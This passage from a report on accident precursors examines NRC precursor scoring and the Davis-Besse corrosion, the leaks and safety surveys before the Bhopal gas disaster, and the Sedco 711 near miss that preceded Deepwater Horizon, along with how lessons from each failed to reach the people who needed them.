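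Hunter takes the absence of any increase as a sign that the NRC's oversight and the owners' risk management remain effective. About seven events a year is weak evidence for this, because a moderate rise or fall would be hard to tell from chance. The count is also a poor guide to the total risk, since two of the precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the risk from all 74.

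Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. The analysts found 63 precursors for 1985 and only 5 for 1997, but part of that drop comes from a cut-off of one in a million that they introduced with the events of 1987. The 1985 count includes 23 events that scored below it. The models and the rules for choosing events also changed several times, and Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the reports.

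### The corrosion found at Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, when they found a cavity beside it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the cracks, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the water in. Engineers had designed the lining to resist corrosion, not to withstand the pressure alone.

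There had been signs since 1999, when fine rust began repeatedly clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the building around the reactor. During refuelling in 2000, workers saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid and left some of them in place. In August 2001, after cracked nozzles had turned up at other plants, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse argued for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002.

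The NRC's analysts eventually scored the event at 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. They combined the cavity and the cracks with other faults from the same period, including an emergency sump that debris might have blocked after a leak. A blocked sump matters much more in a plant whose lid may burst, so scoring the faults separately would have understated the danger.

The score came more than two years after the discovery, too late to help anyone find the cavity. It confirmed that the corrosion was among the worst events at a US plant since Three Mile Island. Before March 2002 there was no known fault to score. A deposit or a dirty filter is not a failed safety system, and an analyst who assumed the lid was sound would have scored either close to zero. People saw the rust but did not work out where it came from, so the lesson was lost before the analysis stage.

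Equipment faults are often discovered late, so the score measures a risk that the plant has already run. Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 were equipment faults, and in Hunter's table each had lasted at least three months. One was a pressurizer relief valve at South Texas, which the NRC provisionally treated as having been out of order for a year.

Analysts could score a suspicion before anyone confirms it. If an engineer in 2000 had thought there was even a 1 in 100 chance that the deposits hid a cavity as dangerous as the one found later, the expected score would have been 0.01 × 0.006, or 60 in a million. That is far above the threshold for a precursor, and an inspection would have been cheap relative to the risk. But many suspicions would pass the same test, and most would turn out to be false alarms.

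### Disputes over the numbers

The nuclear industry objected to the first report at once. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, concluded that the report's estimate of the core damage rate was about 30 times too high. Minogue (1983) relayed this conclusion to colleagues at the NRC in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*.

The Browns Ferry fire shows where such a gap could come from. To keep the core covered, the crew needed either pumps that could force water in at high pressure, or a way to lower the pressure together with pumps that work at low pressure. Basin and colleagues list the chances of failure that each side assumed:

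| What had to fail | First study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Core damage follows if the high-pressure supply fails and then either the crew cannot lower the pressure, or they lower it but the low-pressure pumps fail. The combined probability of these two paths is about 0.33 using the study's figures and about 0.0035 using the institute's, almost 100 times lower.

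Most of the difference comes from the first row. The study assumed that the high-pressure supply was lost, while the institute allowed for repairs then under way and for the small pumps that serve the control rods, which ran throughout the fire. Basin and colleagues agreed that those pumps could probably have supplied enough water if the crew had set them up differently, and a model that leaves out such improvisation will overstate the risk.

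The reviewers worked for Science Applications, the company that had done much of the original study, so their review was somewhat less independent than its title suggests. They thought the scores were good enough to rank events, but conceded that the overall rate was only a rough indicator of past performance and no basis for predictions. In the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's own report, Cottrell similarly warned that the rate could be two or three times too low, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100, a range that includes the institute's factor of 30.

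Adding up the scores can also count an accident twice if it has two causes. Suppose plants call on the two safeguards from the earlier example 10,000 times. The generator fails 100 times and the steam pump 500 times. If the failures are independent, the two should fail together about 5 times. Scoring every generator failure at 0.05 gives a total of 5, which is correct, and scoring every steam pump failure at 0.01 also gives 5. Adding the two totals gives 10, twice the expected number of accidents.

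The first study also used some events twice. The analysts estimated how often backup water pumps fail from eight events, including the pump failures at Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island. They then used that estimate to score other events, and scored Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island as precursors too. According to the report's own foreword, combining event statistics with general failure rates left the result open to different interpretations. Overcounting distorts the ranking of individual events less, because the ranking does not depend on the total. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, judged the programme useful but called for more care in interpreting its results.

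A risk model can also leave out a failure, and refining the other probabilities won't correct for that. Analysts have to decide which further failures to consider alongside each event. In *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, explains that if analysts combined every event with a burst reactor vessel, every event would count as a precursor. Leaving out vessel bursts is sensible, but it assumes that the vessel is sound, and the one at Davis-Besse was not.

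The reporting rules also limit which events the NRC learns about. Sattison says that owners comply almost completely, because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. But, as Tamuz notes, owners need not report an event that falls outside the legal criteria, and its lessons may stay inside the plant.

Even among reported events, many did not fit the models. For the years 1988 to 1993, the analysts scored 162 precursors and listed another 223 events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse, in some cases for lack of information. By 1997 no events were in that category. Sattison argues that when a noteworthy event does not fit the risk model, the model may be inadequate. If so, analysts who set aside events they cannot score may be discarding evidence they need to improve the model.

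## Leaks and safety audits before the Bhopal disaster

Factories in the Indian city of Bhopal had no on-site inspectors like the NRC's. In the early 1980s the state government had two factory inspectors there, and each had to visit more than 400 factories a year by public transport (Ayres and Rohatgi, *Bhopal*, 1987). Union Carbide India Limited, which was 51 per cent owned by the US chemical company Union Carbide, ran a pesticide plant in the city. On the night of 2 December 1984, a runaway reaction in a storage tank at the plant released a cloud of poisonous gas that killed thousands of people.

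Several of the leaks at Bhopal before the disaster injured people, and one killed a worker. Most of the earlier leaks also happened in a different way from the disaster, though many accounts describe them as harmless and nearly identical to it. The warning that most closely matched the disaster was about another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia.

### Methyl isocyanate and the missing safeguards

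The Bhopal plant used methyl isocyanate (MIC) to make the insecticide Sevin. MIC is a colourless liquid that boils at 39°C. Its vapour is about twice as heavy as air, so a cloud of it stays near the ground, where it burns people's eyes and lungs.

MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water. Its molecules can also join in threes to form a solid called trimer, a reaction that gives off more heat and that rust speeds up. Both reactions go faster as the liquid warms, so if they release heat faster than the tank can lose it, the temperature climbs out of control. Ayres and Rohatgi write that trimer forms up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Union Carbide's manual therefore called for storage near 0°C, and in any case below 15°C.

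Union Carbide's investigators concluded that 450 to 900 kilograms of water had entered tank 610, which held about 41 tonnes of MIC. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of their report, puts the temperature in the tank at more than 200°C. Gas escaped through the safety valve for about two hours. The plant had several safeguards, but few of them were any use that night:

| Safeguard | Purpose | State on 2 December 1984 |
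|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold and slow any reaction | Off since June, with the liquid at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Almost empty, but nobody opened the valve to it |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of use, with a corroded length of pipe missing |
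| Water curtain | Knock down escaping gas | Reached 12–15 metres, while the gas came out at 33 metres |

In *Rethinking Bhopal*, the process safety specialist Kenneth Bloch gives the alarm's setting as 11°C. The refrigeration had been turned off to save electricity, so the liquid was always warmer than that. Staff disconnected the alarm instead of resetting it, which left the plant without its automatic warning.

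Engineers disagree about how much the safeguards would have helped if they had been working. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, thinks they could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) argues that they were too small for the amount of MIC on site. Ayres and Rohatgi think that the accident would have been very serious even with the refrigeration and scrubber running, and that lighting the flare would have caused an explosion.

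The scrubber could neutralise at most about eight tonnes an hour. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that about a third of the MIC turned solid in the tank, which would mean that some 27 tonnes escaped in two hours, or nearly 14 tonnes an hour. A working scrubber might have removed about half of the gas. Refrigeration might have helped more, because the MIC would have reacted more slowly in a colder tank and the alarm could have stayed connected.

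The safeguards also depended on one another. Bloch points out that a single pump circulated the liquid through the refrigeration unit and gave access to the spare tank. Seals on the plant's MIC pumps leaked about once every 24 days per pump. When the circulation pump failed, the plant lost several layers of protection at once, much as nuclear plants did when their backup systems shared a cause of failure.

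Estimates of the death toll depend on who counted and over what period. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* gives about 2,000 deaths within a short time. Ayres and Rohatgi give at least 1,750 and probably as many as 2,500, and note that many victims died after fleeing to areas where nobody kept a systematic count. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports close to 3,800 immediate deaths. The physician Ingrid Eckerman, in the *Asian-Pacific Newsletter on Occupational Health and Safety* (2006), puts the toll in the first weeks at 8,000. People continued to die of the effects for years.

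### The earlier fire and leaks

On 24 November 1978 a fire broke out in the store of naphthol, another ingredient of Sevin. It took ten hours to control and caused a heavy financial loss, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*, published by Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors. A campaigner quoted by DNA India dates the fire to 1982 and claims the management hushed it up. Neither account mentions injuries or a cause.

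The plant began making MIC in February 1980. In December 1981 phosgene, a highly toxic chemical used to make MIC, splashed Mohammed Ashraf Khan while he was repairing a pipe. He panicked, pulled off his mask, breathed in the gas and died on 25 December. Managers blamed him for removing the mask, while his union blamed a faulty valve and the lack of a protective overall. When opposition members raised his death in the state assembly, the labour minister said he had inspected the factory himself and found its arrangements adequate. The state government also commissioned a report from a local chemistry professor, which the minister later denied having seen.

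Sources differ on the leaks of early 1982. Bhopal Medical Appeal describes a phosgene leak on 9 February that left 16 workers seriously ill. Eckerman reports a phosgene leak in January that put 24 workers in hospital, none of whom had been told to wear a mask, and a methyl isocyanate (MIC) leak in February that affected 18. Workers protested, and in May Union Carbide sent a team to survey the plant's safety. In August, liquid MIC burned an engineer over 30 per cent of his body.

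The most serious leak of that year came on 5 October. As an operator opened a valve on an MIC pipe, a joint broke and released MIC, chloroform and hydrochloric acid. Eckerman reports that three workers were injured, while Bhopal Medical Appeal reports four. Gas also reached houses outside the plant for the first time. Residents' eyes burned, and they fled and stayed away for several hours.

The union put up 6,000 warning posters after one of the 1982 leaks, and one of its leaders went on hunger strike at the factory gate. Management banned political and union meetings inside the factory and laid off two union leaders. Eckerman writes that MIC, phosgene, chlorine and other chemicals continued to leak regularly in 1983 and 1984, but she does not describe individual leaks, so it is unclear from her account whether any resembled the disaster.

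In the earlier leaks whose cause is known, the chemical escaped from a pipe or valve while somebody was working on it. In the disaster, water got into a tank and reacted there. A good investigation of the earlier leaks would have led to sounder valves, better protective clothing and stricter rules for opening pipes. These would have protected workers, and the valves might also have kept water out of the tank, but nothing in the leaks pointed to a runaway reaction.

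Investigating the October leak could still have saved many lives, because the leak showed that gas could reach the neighbours, and an investigator could have asked what they should do next time. In 1984 the plant had no emergency plan for them. Its siren sounded about 20 times a week, so it was little use as a warning, and on the night of the disaster staff followed company policy and turned off the outside siren after five minutes. Many people ran in the same direction as the gas. Macleod thinks that many could have survived by staying indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth, advice that would have cost almost nothing to give.

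### The 1982 survey and the local warnings

Ayres and Rohatgi quote four findings by the Union Carbide team that visited in May 1982:

- Workers cleaned filters without first fitting slip blinds, metal plates that seal off a pipe.
- Leaking valves were fairly common.
- Material from the scrubber could apparently get into the tank and contaminate it.
- The pressure gauge on the phosgene tank was bad.

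By one account of the disaster, water entered the tank while workers were washing filter pipes without slip blinds. The team had noticed this practice two and a half years earlier, but was worried that chemicals would leak out and injure the cleaners. Its finding about the scrubber came closer to identifying the danger of water entering the tank, since caustic soda solution is mostly water.

The plant's managers received the report in September 1982. The works manager, J. Mukund, later told an Indian newspaper that they had made all the improvements it called for. Ayres and Rohatgi consider this much too optimistic, Macleod says that Union Carbide did not follow up, and United Nations University lists the unimplemented findings among the plant's failures. Later evidence contradicts Mukund's claim on slip blinds at least. The worker who washed the pipes on 2 December 1984 said that nobody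 had fitted one, and his supervisor found no instruction to do so on the maintenance sheet. The plant may have begun fitting them in 1982 and later stopped, but Union Carbide had no American advisers living there after that year who might have noticed.

Raajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, published the article "Please Save This City" on 17 September 1982. Two weeks later, days before the October leak, he compared living in Bhopal to sitting on the mouth of a volcano. He repeated his warning in a national newspaper in June 1984. Keswani was right about the scale of the danger, and his articles gave the authorities good reason to order a thorough inspection, but the authorities did not respond.

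A Bhopal lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on the company in March 1983, complaining that the plant endangered its workers and neighbours. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 06* quotes Mukund's reply that the allegations were "baseless". In August 1984, when the refrigeration had been off for about two months, a union leader complained of polluted air and dangerous chemicals. Mukund answered the same day, telling him to stop making vague complaints and assuring him that company policy was to provide a safe workplace.

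Mukund reasonably called the complaints vague, because neither, as quoted, identified a fault that an engineer could repair. But he had already read the 1982 survey, which did identify such faults.

### The warning from West Virginia

The Institute plant had made MIC since the 1960s, and Union Carbide had supplied the basic design for Bhopal. A company team inspected Institute in July 1984 and submitted its report on 11 September. The team was concerned that a runaway reaction could start in a storage tank and that the response might not be "timely or effective enough to prevent catastrophic failure of the tank". It explained that MIC could sit in the tanks for a long time when the unit was not running continuously. Staff then paid the tanks less attention and took fewer samples, so contamination was more likely to go unnoticed.

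According to Bloch, the team was thinking of a leak of cooling water from the condenser of the still that purified the MIC. Water had already contaminated MIC this way at the Institute plant in West Virginia, with milder consequences. Of the known earlier events, these leaks most closely resemble the disaster, because they involved the same chemical and the same contaminant.

Union Carbide acknowledged that the survey did not reach Bhopal. Henry Waxman, a member of the US Congress, made the survey public early in 1985, and Jackson Browning, the company's director of health and safety, responded at a news conference. *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company said it had "no reason to share" the report with the managers in Bhopal because their plant did not use the cooling system at fault.

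The refrigeration for the Bhopal tanks used a coolant without water. But Bloch argues that the still's condenser was the likely source of the leak, and that a pipe ran from the condenser to the tanks in Bhopal too. In any case, the team's point about neglected tanks applied to Bhopal a few weeks after they made it. Tank 610 was full by 22 October. Nobody had mixed its contents since the circulation pump failed on 19 October, and staff could not sample them properly without the pump.

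Union Carbide called the survey a worst-case exercise by a "devil's advocate" and said the danger had not been imminent. But the managers at Institute had given the survey immediate attention, and Browning said that a "simple change in procedures" had removed the risk. The company therefore took the warning seriously before the Bhopal disaster, so it could not easily argue that the warning mattered only in hindsight.

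Counting leaks would not have revealed this danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency found 28 MIC leaks at Institute between 1980 and 1984, but its spokesman said they were not the type that occurred at Bhopal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*.

### How the water got in

Investigators have never agreed on how the water got into tank 610, and each explanation changes which warning could have prevented the disaster.

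The Indian government's scientists concluded that the water came from the filter washing and, with no slip blind to stop it, flowed back through the vent pipes and leaking valves to the tank, more than 100 metres away. Sceptics reply that the water had too little pressure to climb seven metres and travel 150 metres, that closed valves would have blocked it, and that investigators found no water in the pipe when they drilled into it two months later. Macleod notes that hot gas could have cleared the pipe and that nobody knows which valves were open. If the scientists were right, a slip blind would have stopped the water, and acting on the 1982 survey would have prevented the disaster.

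Union Carbide came to blame sabotage, but in March 1985 it said only that a deliberate act was possible. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* that Browning thought it unlikely that anyone had confused the water and nitrogen lines, which had different colours, labels and fittings, while the chairman, Warren Anderson, said he could not "impute malice". The company went further in 1988, when the consultant Ashok Kalelkar argued in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* that a disgruntled employee had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose to spoil the batch. His evidence included the missing gauge, a running hose and signs that workers had altered the logs.

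Everyone who was on shift disputes Union Carbide's sabotage theory. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* adds that Kalelkar, who was presented as an independent consultant, had been on the team Union Carbide organised. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* quotes the objection that a saboteur was unlikely to have known more than the company's own engineers. However, *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* records that Union Carbide at first had limited access to documents and staff, which is a fair reason for its account changing.

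Investigating the earlier leaks would not have stopped a saboteur, if there was one, and neither would a slip blind. Union Carbide argued that no safety system can guard against malice. But a saboteur who only wanted to ruin a batch could not have expected to kill thousands of people. Whether his act did so depended on how much MIC the tank held, how warm the MIC was, and what safeguards there were between the safety valve and the city.

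Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, offer an explanation that requires neither sabotage nor water travelling 150 metres. They trace it to an earlier improvisation by operators, who began using nitrogen pressure to push MIC out of the tanks because the plant's transfer pumps were unreliable. To build up that pressure, they had to close the tanks' vent valves, which stopped the flow of nitrogen that had kept air out of the vent pipes. The pipes were made of carbon steel because it was cheaper than the stainless steel that Union Carbide's standards required. They rusted, the rust turned MIC vapour into trimer, and the trimer clogged the pipes. Workers then washed it out with water.

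On 30 November and 1 December, tank 610 would not hold pressure. Bloch and Vaughen suspect that workers flushed its clogged vent valve with water, which entered the tank because trimer had also stopped the next valve from closing. This would explain a hose and a missing gauge without sabotage. It is a reconstruction, however, and the workers say the water came from the filter washing.

If Bloch and Vaughen are right, Bhopal did have harmless precursors in the earlier occasions when workers washed the pipes and no water got through. Nobody would have reported these as near misses, because washing was ordinary work. The Indian scientists found that staff had come to accept the clogging and washing as routine and did not appreciate the danger. This is normalisation of deviance, and a report from Institute about water in MIC tanks would have given staff a direct reason to question these routines.

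Macleod describes two other ways the water could have got in. Somebody may have connected a water hose instead of a nitrogen hose, despite the labels. She notes that some 150,000 British drivers a year make a similar mistake by putting the wrong fuel in their cars. In that case, the best remaining chance of preventing the disaster was to find out why the tank was not holding pressure before trying again. Alternatively, water may have seeped in over six weeks, and the regular sampling that the Institute team had wanted could have revealed it. Macleod thinks it is now too late to know what happened.

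### Safety investigations during the cost cuts

The plant had been losing money since 1982, and in 1983 the company made deep cuts in staff, maintenance and training to save money. Eckerman writes that the company cut the operating shifts from twelve to six and the maintenance shifts from six to two. A few days before the disaster, it abolished the post of maintenance supervisor on the second and third shifts.

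Managers already knew from the manual that MIC should be kept cold, and they turned off the refrigeration anyway. More reports to that effect would probably have changed little. But managers do seem to have underestimated how dangerous the stored MIC remained after production stopped. The supervisor on the night of the disaster was convinced that there could be no leak because production had stopped.

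The Institute survey could have corrected this mistake, because it described tanks in long-term storage as being at greater risk. It was submitted nearly four weeks before workers started filling tank 610 and six weeks before they put the scrubber on standby. Union Carbide could have told Bhopal to store less MIC, turn the refrigeration back on, take regular samples and keep the scrubber running until the tanks were empty. The extra cost would have been small compared with the value of the plant and the lives at risk.

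But the 1982 survey had also come from Union Carbide, and the plant had reported problems as fixed when at least one was not. It might have responded to a mailed copy of the Institute report in the same way. A direct order, followed by a visit to check, would probably have reduced the number of deaths, and might have prevented the disaster if the water seeped in slowly or came from a deliberate flush. The case is weaker than at Three Mile Island, where engineers had already written the instruction the operators needed.

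### The release at Institute in August 1985

After Bhopal, Union Carbide stopped making MIC-based pesticides at Institute for five months and spent about $5 million on safety at the MIC unit. The company declared that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen there. On 11 August 1985, three months after production resumed, a cloud of toxic gas escaped from another part of the plant. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28.

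Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster* traces the release to a reactor that workers were using as a temporary storage tank. It held aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient, dissolved in a solvent. From 1 August steam leaked unnoticed into the reactor's heating jacket, and the solvent boiled off. On 7 August operators pumped out the reactor and believed it was empty, but about 500 gallons remained in its curved base, where the level indicators could not detect them. The steam kept flowing. A control room computer could have displayed the rising temperature, but nobody called up the reading for a tank they thought was empty. Four days later the oxime reached about 150°C and began to decompose, which produced more heat.

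The company had made the MIC unit safer but had not applied the wider lesson of its 1984 survey, that a reactive chemical in storage is dangerous partly because people stop watching it. In its defence, the release was far less deadly than Bhopal and came from a small, older unit that the company was about to replace.

The warning to the neighbours also came late. The shift supervisor used a computer program to predict where the cloud would go. He did not know what had escaped, so he entered MIC as a substitute. The program predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, but it drifted over houses and a shopping centre. The plant called the county's emergency office about 11 minutes after the release began and did not at first recommend an evacuation. The following Friday Anderson promised that the company would "pull the cord first" and apologise later if the alarm proved unnecessary.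 According to Coppock, the company says it then gave its staff less discretion over when to call the emergency services and began auditing safety at its plants more intensively.

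## The North Sea well incident four months before Deepwater Horizon

Union Carbide said it had no reason to send the Institute survey to Bhopal because the two plants used different cooling systems. Transocean, a Swiss-based drilling rig owner, made a similar argument about a near miss on one of its rigs in the North Sea. Four months after that near miss, another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on BP's Macondo well, killing eleven men. According to *Lessons Learned from Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, an appendix to the plans for a Canadian drilling programme, oil and gas flowed from the well for 87 days, and a US court put the spill at 3.19 million barrels.

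### How mud holds back oil and gas

Oil and gas deep in the rock are under high pressure and will flow into a well that reaches them. While drilling, the crew keeps the well full of mud, a fluid heavy enough to hold the oil and gas back. If the pressure in the well drops below the pressure in the rock, the well is "underbalanced", and only a physical barrier such as a valve or a cement plug keeps the oil and gas out. Drillers call an unwanted inflow a kick, which becomes a blowout if nobody controls it.

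A wide pipe called the riser runs from the sea floor up to a floating rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves at the bottom of the riser, can close off the well. Closing it doesn't stop gas that has already passed, which expands as it rises and reaches the rig within minutes. Crews therefore try to pick up early signs of a kick, which is an unplanned flow of fluid into the well. They mainly do this by comparing the fluid they pump into the well with the fluid that returns to tanks called pits. If more comes back than went in, something else is entering the well.

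Before leaving a well or preparing it for production, the crew replaces much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter. At Macondo this would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi). The crew first checks the barrier with a negative pressure test, also called an inflow test. They lower the pressure inside the well while most of the mud is still available, close the well and watch. If the barrier is sound, the pressure stays constant and nothing flows.

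Once the test is over, crews tend to relax. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by lawyers for President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, cites a study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one of which happened while a crew was abandoning a well. But a kick is harder to see at this stage because the crew is moving large volumes of different fluids between tanks.

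### What happened on Sedco 711

On 23 December 2009 the rig Sedco 711 was preparing a well for production in Shell's Bardolino field, in the British part of the North Sea. A mechanical valve deep in the well held back the oil and gas. The crew tested it from above and then with an inflow test, and it passed both times. They began replacing the mud with seawater, the well became underbalanced, and the valve failed.

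The crew had sent the returning mud to reserve pits, where they could not easily compare it with what they had pumped in. The mudlogger, a technician who monitors the returning fluid, still noticed an increase and reported it. The driller attributed it to something other than a leaking well. The flow kept increasing, but the mudlogger did not report it again. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes Shell's own investigation, which found that the successful test had led to a "blinkered approach". Despite clear signs of trouble, the crew looked for explanations in the rig's equipment.

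Gas rose up the riser and mud sprayed across the deck. Some of the crew ran to the lifeboats, according to Fox News' *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast*, which drew on internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The drillers stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that squeezes shut around the drill pipe. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* adds that they then closed the pipe rams, a second set of valves, and had the well under control.

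Nobody was hurt, and a little under a tonne of mud went into the sea. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill puts the loss at 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. The Chemical Safety Board gives the financial loss as 5.2 million euros, so one of them may have the currency wrong.

Corcoran asks what kept the consequences from being worse. In this incident, it was partly the blowout preventer, which worked as designed, and partly luck. The crew closed the preventer only after gas had got past it, and the gas happened not to ignite.

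### What happened on the Deepwater Horizon

BP had finished drilling the Macondo well by April 2010 and wanted to leave it until it was ready to produce oil. The barrier at the bottom was cement, which the contractor Halliburton had pumped in on the night of 19 April. The next afternoon, the crew began a negative pressure test, the only test that could check this cement.

Three times, the crew opened the drill pipe to let the pressure fall and then closed it. Each time the pressure rose again, finally reaching 1,400 psi. All the companies involved now agree that this meant oil and gas were leaking into the well. The crew discussed the reading at length. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a senior member of Transocean's crew, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed on the closed rubber ring and passed the pressure down into the well. He reportedly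 said it happened all the time. Transocean has challenged this account, and Anderson died in the explosion, but the BP witnesses' accounts agree. The commission's lawyers found no expert who thought the effect existed.

BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe. The pressure there stayed at zero for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The readings should have matched because both pipes led into the same well. A thick fluid that BP had used to separate the mud from the seawater may have blocked the kill line. At about eight o'clock everyone accepted the second test as a success, and the crew began replacing the mud in the riser with seawater.

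The pressure in the drill pipe was rising from 9.01 p.m., although the pumps were running at a constant rate. At 9.08 the crew stopped the pumps, and the mudlogger checked a camera and saw no flow, though the sensor data show that fluid was still coming out. The pressure rose another 250 psi in the next six minutes. Meanwhile the crew had begun sending the returning fluid overboard, so they could no longer measure it in the pits. At about 9.30 the driller noticed a difference in pressure between the two pipes and stopped the pumps again. He and Anderson discussed it for about ten minutes without checking whether the well was flowing. Mud reached the rig floor soon after 9.40, and the first explosion followed at 9.49.

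| | Sedco 711, 23 December 2009 | Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work | Prepare the well for production | Leave the well temporarily |
| Barrier | Mechanical valve | Cement |
| Negative pressure test | Passed, and the valve failed later | Failed, but the crew accepted it |
| Returning fluid | Sent to reserve pits | Moved between pits, then sent overboard |
| Response to warning signs | Looked for causes on the rig | Accepted the "bladder effect", then missed or misread later signs |
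| Blowout preventer | Closed late, but sealed the well | Closed too late to keep gas from the rig |
| Gas on the rig | Did not ignite | Exploded |

### Where the lesson went

Shell completed its investigation on 26 January 2010, twelve weeks before the blowout. Transocean prepared a presentation for a conference call in March, warning that "tested barriers can fail". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that only supervisors on North Sea rigs joined the call. Fox News describes calls with managers across the company's fleet of nearly 150 rigs, but the commission had access to sworn testimony and internal documents, so its account is more reliable.

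At the end of March, Transocean's well operations manager in the Gulf of Mexico was still "on the fence" about issuing an advisory. His colleagues in the North Sea replied that Shell expected a change to Transocean's well control handbook. The advisory issued on 5 April set out the new handbook text. Before replacing mud with a lighter fluid, the crew had to work out how much they would pump and how fast, where each fluid would be, what the pressures would be, and when the well would become underbalanced. Transocean added, "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested."

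The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the advisory went by email to the general manager for North America, who was responsible for forwarding it to the rigs in the Gulf. He was on holiday and later testified that he never saw it. Neither he nor the person covering for him passed it on. Transocean had also posted the advisory on its internal document system, which notified only staff who had subscribed to updates.

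This probably explains why the sources conflict. Transocean told the British Parliament that it had issued the advisory to all its installations, and Fox News reported that the Deepwater Horizon's crew "was warned". The advisory was available to the crew, but neither official inquiry found anyone on the rig who had read it.

Transocean wrote a fuller advisory on 14 April, covering the crew's misplaced trust in the test, the difficulty of monitoring the pits and the way people had explained away the data, but sent this one only to the North Sea. Its title referred to well "completion", the stage that prepares a well for production, and Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf admitted that drilling staff might not read an advisory with that label. Like Babcock and Wilcox after Davis-Besse, Transocean had analysed the event well but failed to get the lesson to everyone who needed it.

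BP was even less likely to hear about the incident. Shell reported it to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which was satisfied with the companies' response and published nothing. Fitzsimmons writes in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* that the event took about eight months to become public, by which time the Deepwater Horizon had sunk.

### The kick at Macondo in March

The Deepwater Horizon's crew also had its own warning. On 8 March 2010, during drilling, the Macondo well kicked and flowed for about 30 minutes before anyone noticed, gaining 35 barrels of fluid. In 2009, Transocean's crews had caught 84 per cent of their kicks before the gain reached 20 barrels. The drill pipe became stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the blockage. The driller, two of his assistants and the mudlogger on duty on 8 March were also on duty on 20 April.

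BP did follow this up. Its geologists and engineers studied the kick, and on 18 March the company sent its Gulf drilling staff a list of lessons. BP told them to discuss any change in the pressure data, however subtle, and to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". John Guide, the BP manager responsible for the rig's work, thought the crew had been slow and told BP's supervisors on the rig to "up their game". He also spoke to Transocean's staff and the mudlogging company.

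The follow-up dealt mostly with geology. BP's rules required the kick to be entered in its incident reporting system, but nobody entered it, and Guide said he had not known that this kind of event had to be reported there. Transocean's report attributed the kick to drilling into abnormal pressure and proposed no corrective action. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither company investigated why the crew had taken half an hour to notice the kick, or connected the delay with the Sedco 711 incident or with another late detection on a Transocean rig off West Africa in February 2009.

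Guide later conceded that the crew's extra care had lasted only until the negative pressure test. BP had told them to watch closely while drilling, and after the test they thought the dangerous part was over. The advisory of 5 April had addressed this specific lapse in attention.

### Transocean's reply

After the blowout, Transocean argued that the North Sea event was irrelevant because it had happened in another sea and during completion, and because a different kind of barrier had failed. The National Commission called these "largely cosmetic differences" in its main report, as quoted in Offshore Engineer.

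The commission is right about the stage when the crews were replacing mud with seawater. Transocean's own remedy was to plan the operation and keep monitoring the well, which applies whether a valve or cement seals the well, and regardless of location.

A more important difference is that Sedco 711's barrier passed its test and failed afterwards, while the Macondo cement failed its test and the crew misread the result. Offshore Engineer blurs this difference by classing the North Sea event as another negative test failure. A warning that a barrier can fail after passing its test does not explain how to recognise a failed test.

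Transocean also argued that the advisory only restated good practice the crew already knew. The commission's lawyers replied that there was no evidence the crew had followed any of the advisory's five steps that night. This does not quite answer the argument, since people can know a rule and not follow it. But when questioned about one point in the advisory, the rig manager admitted he had not known it.

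### What the advisory could have changed

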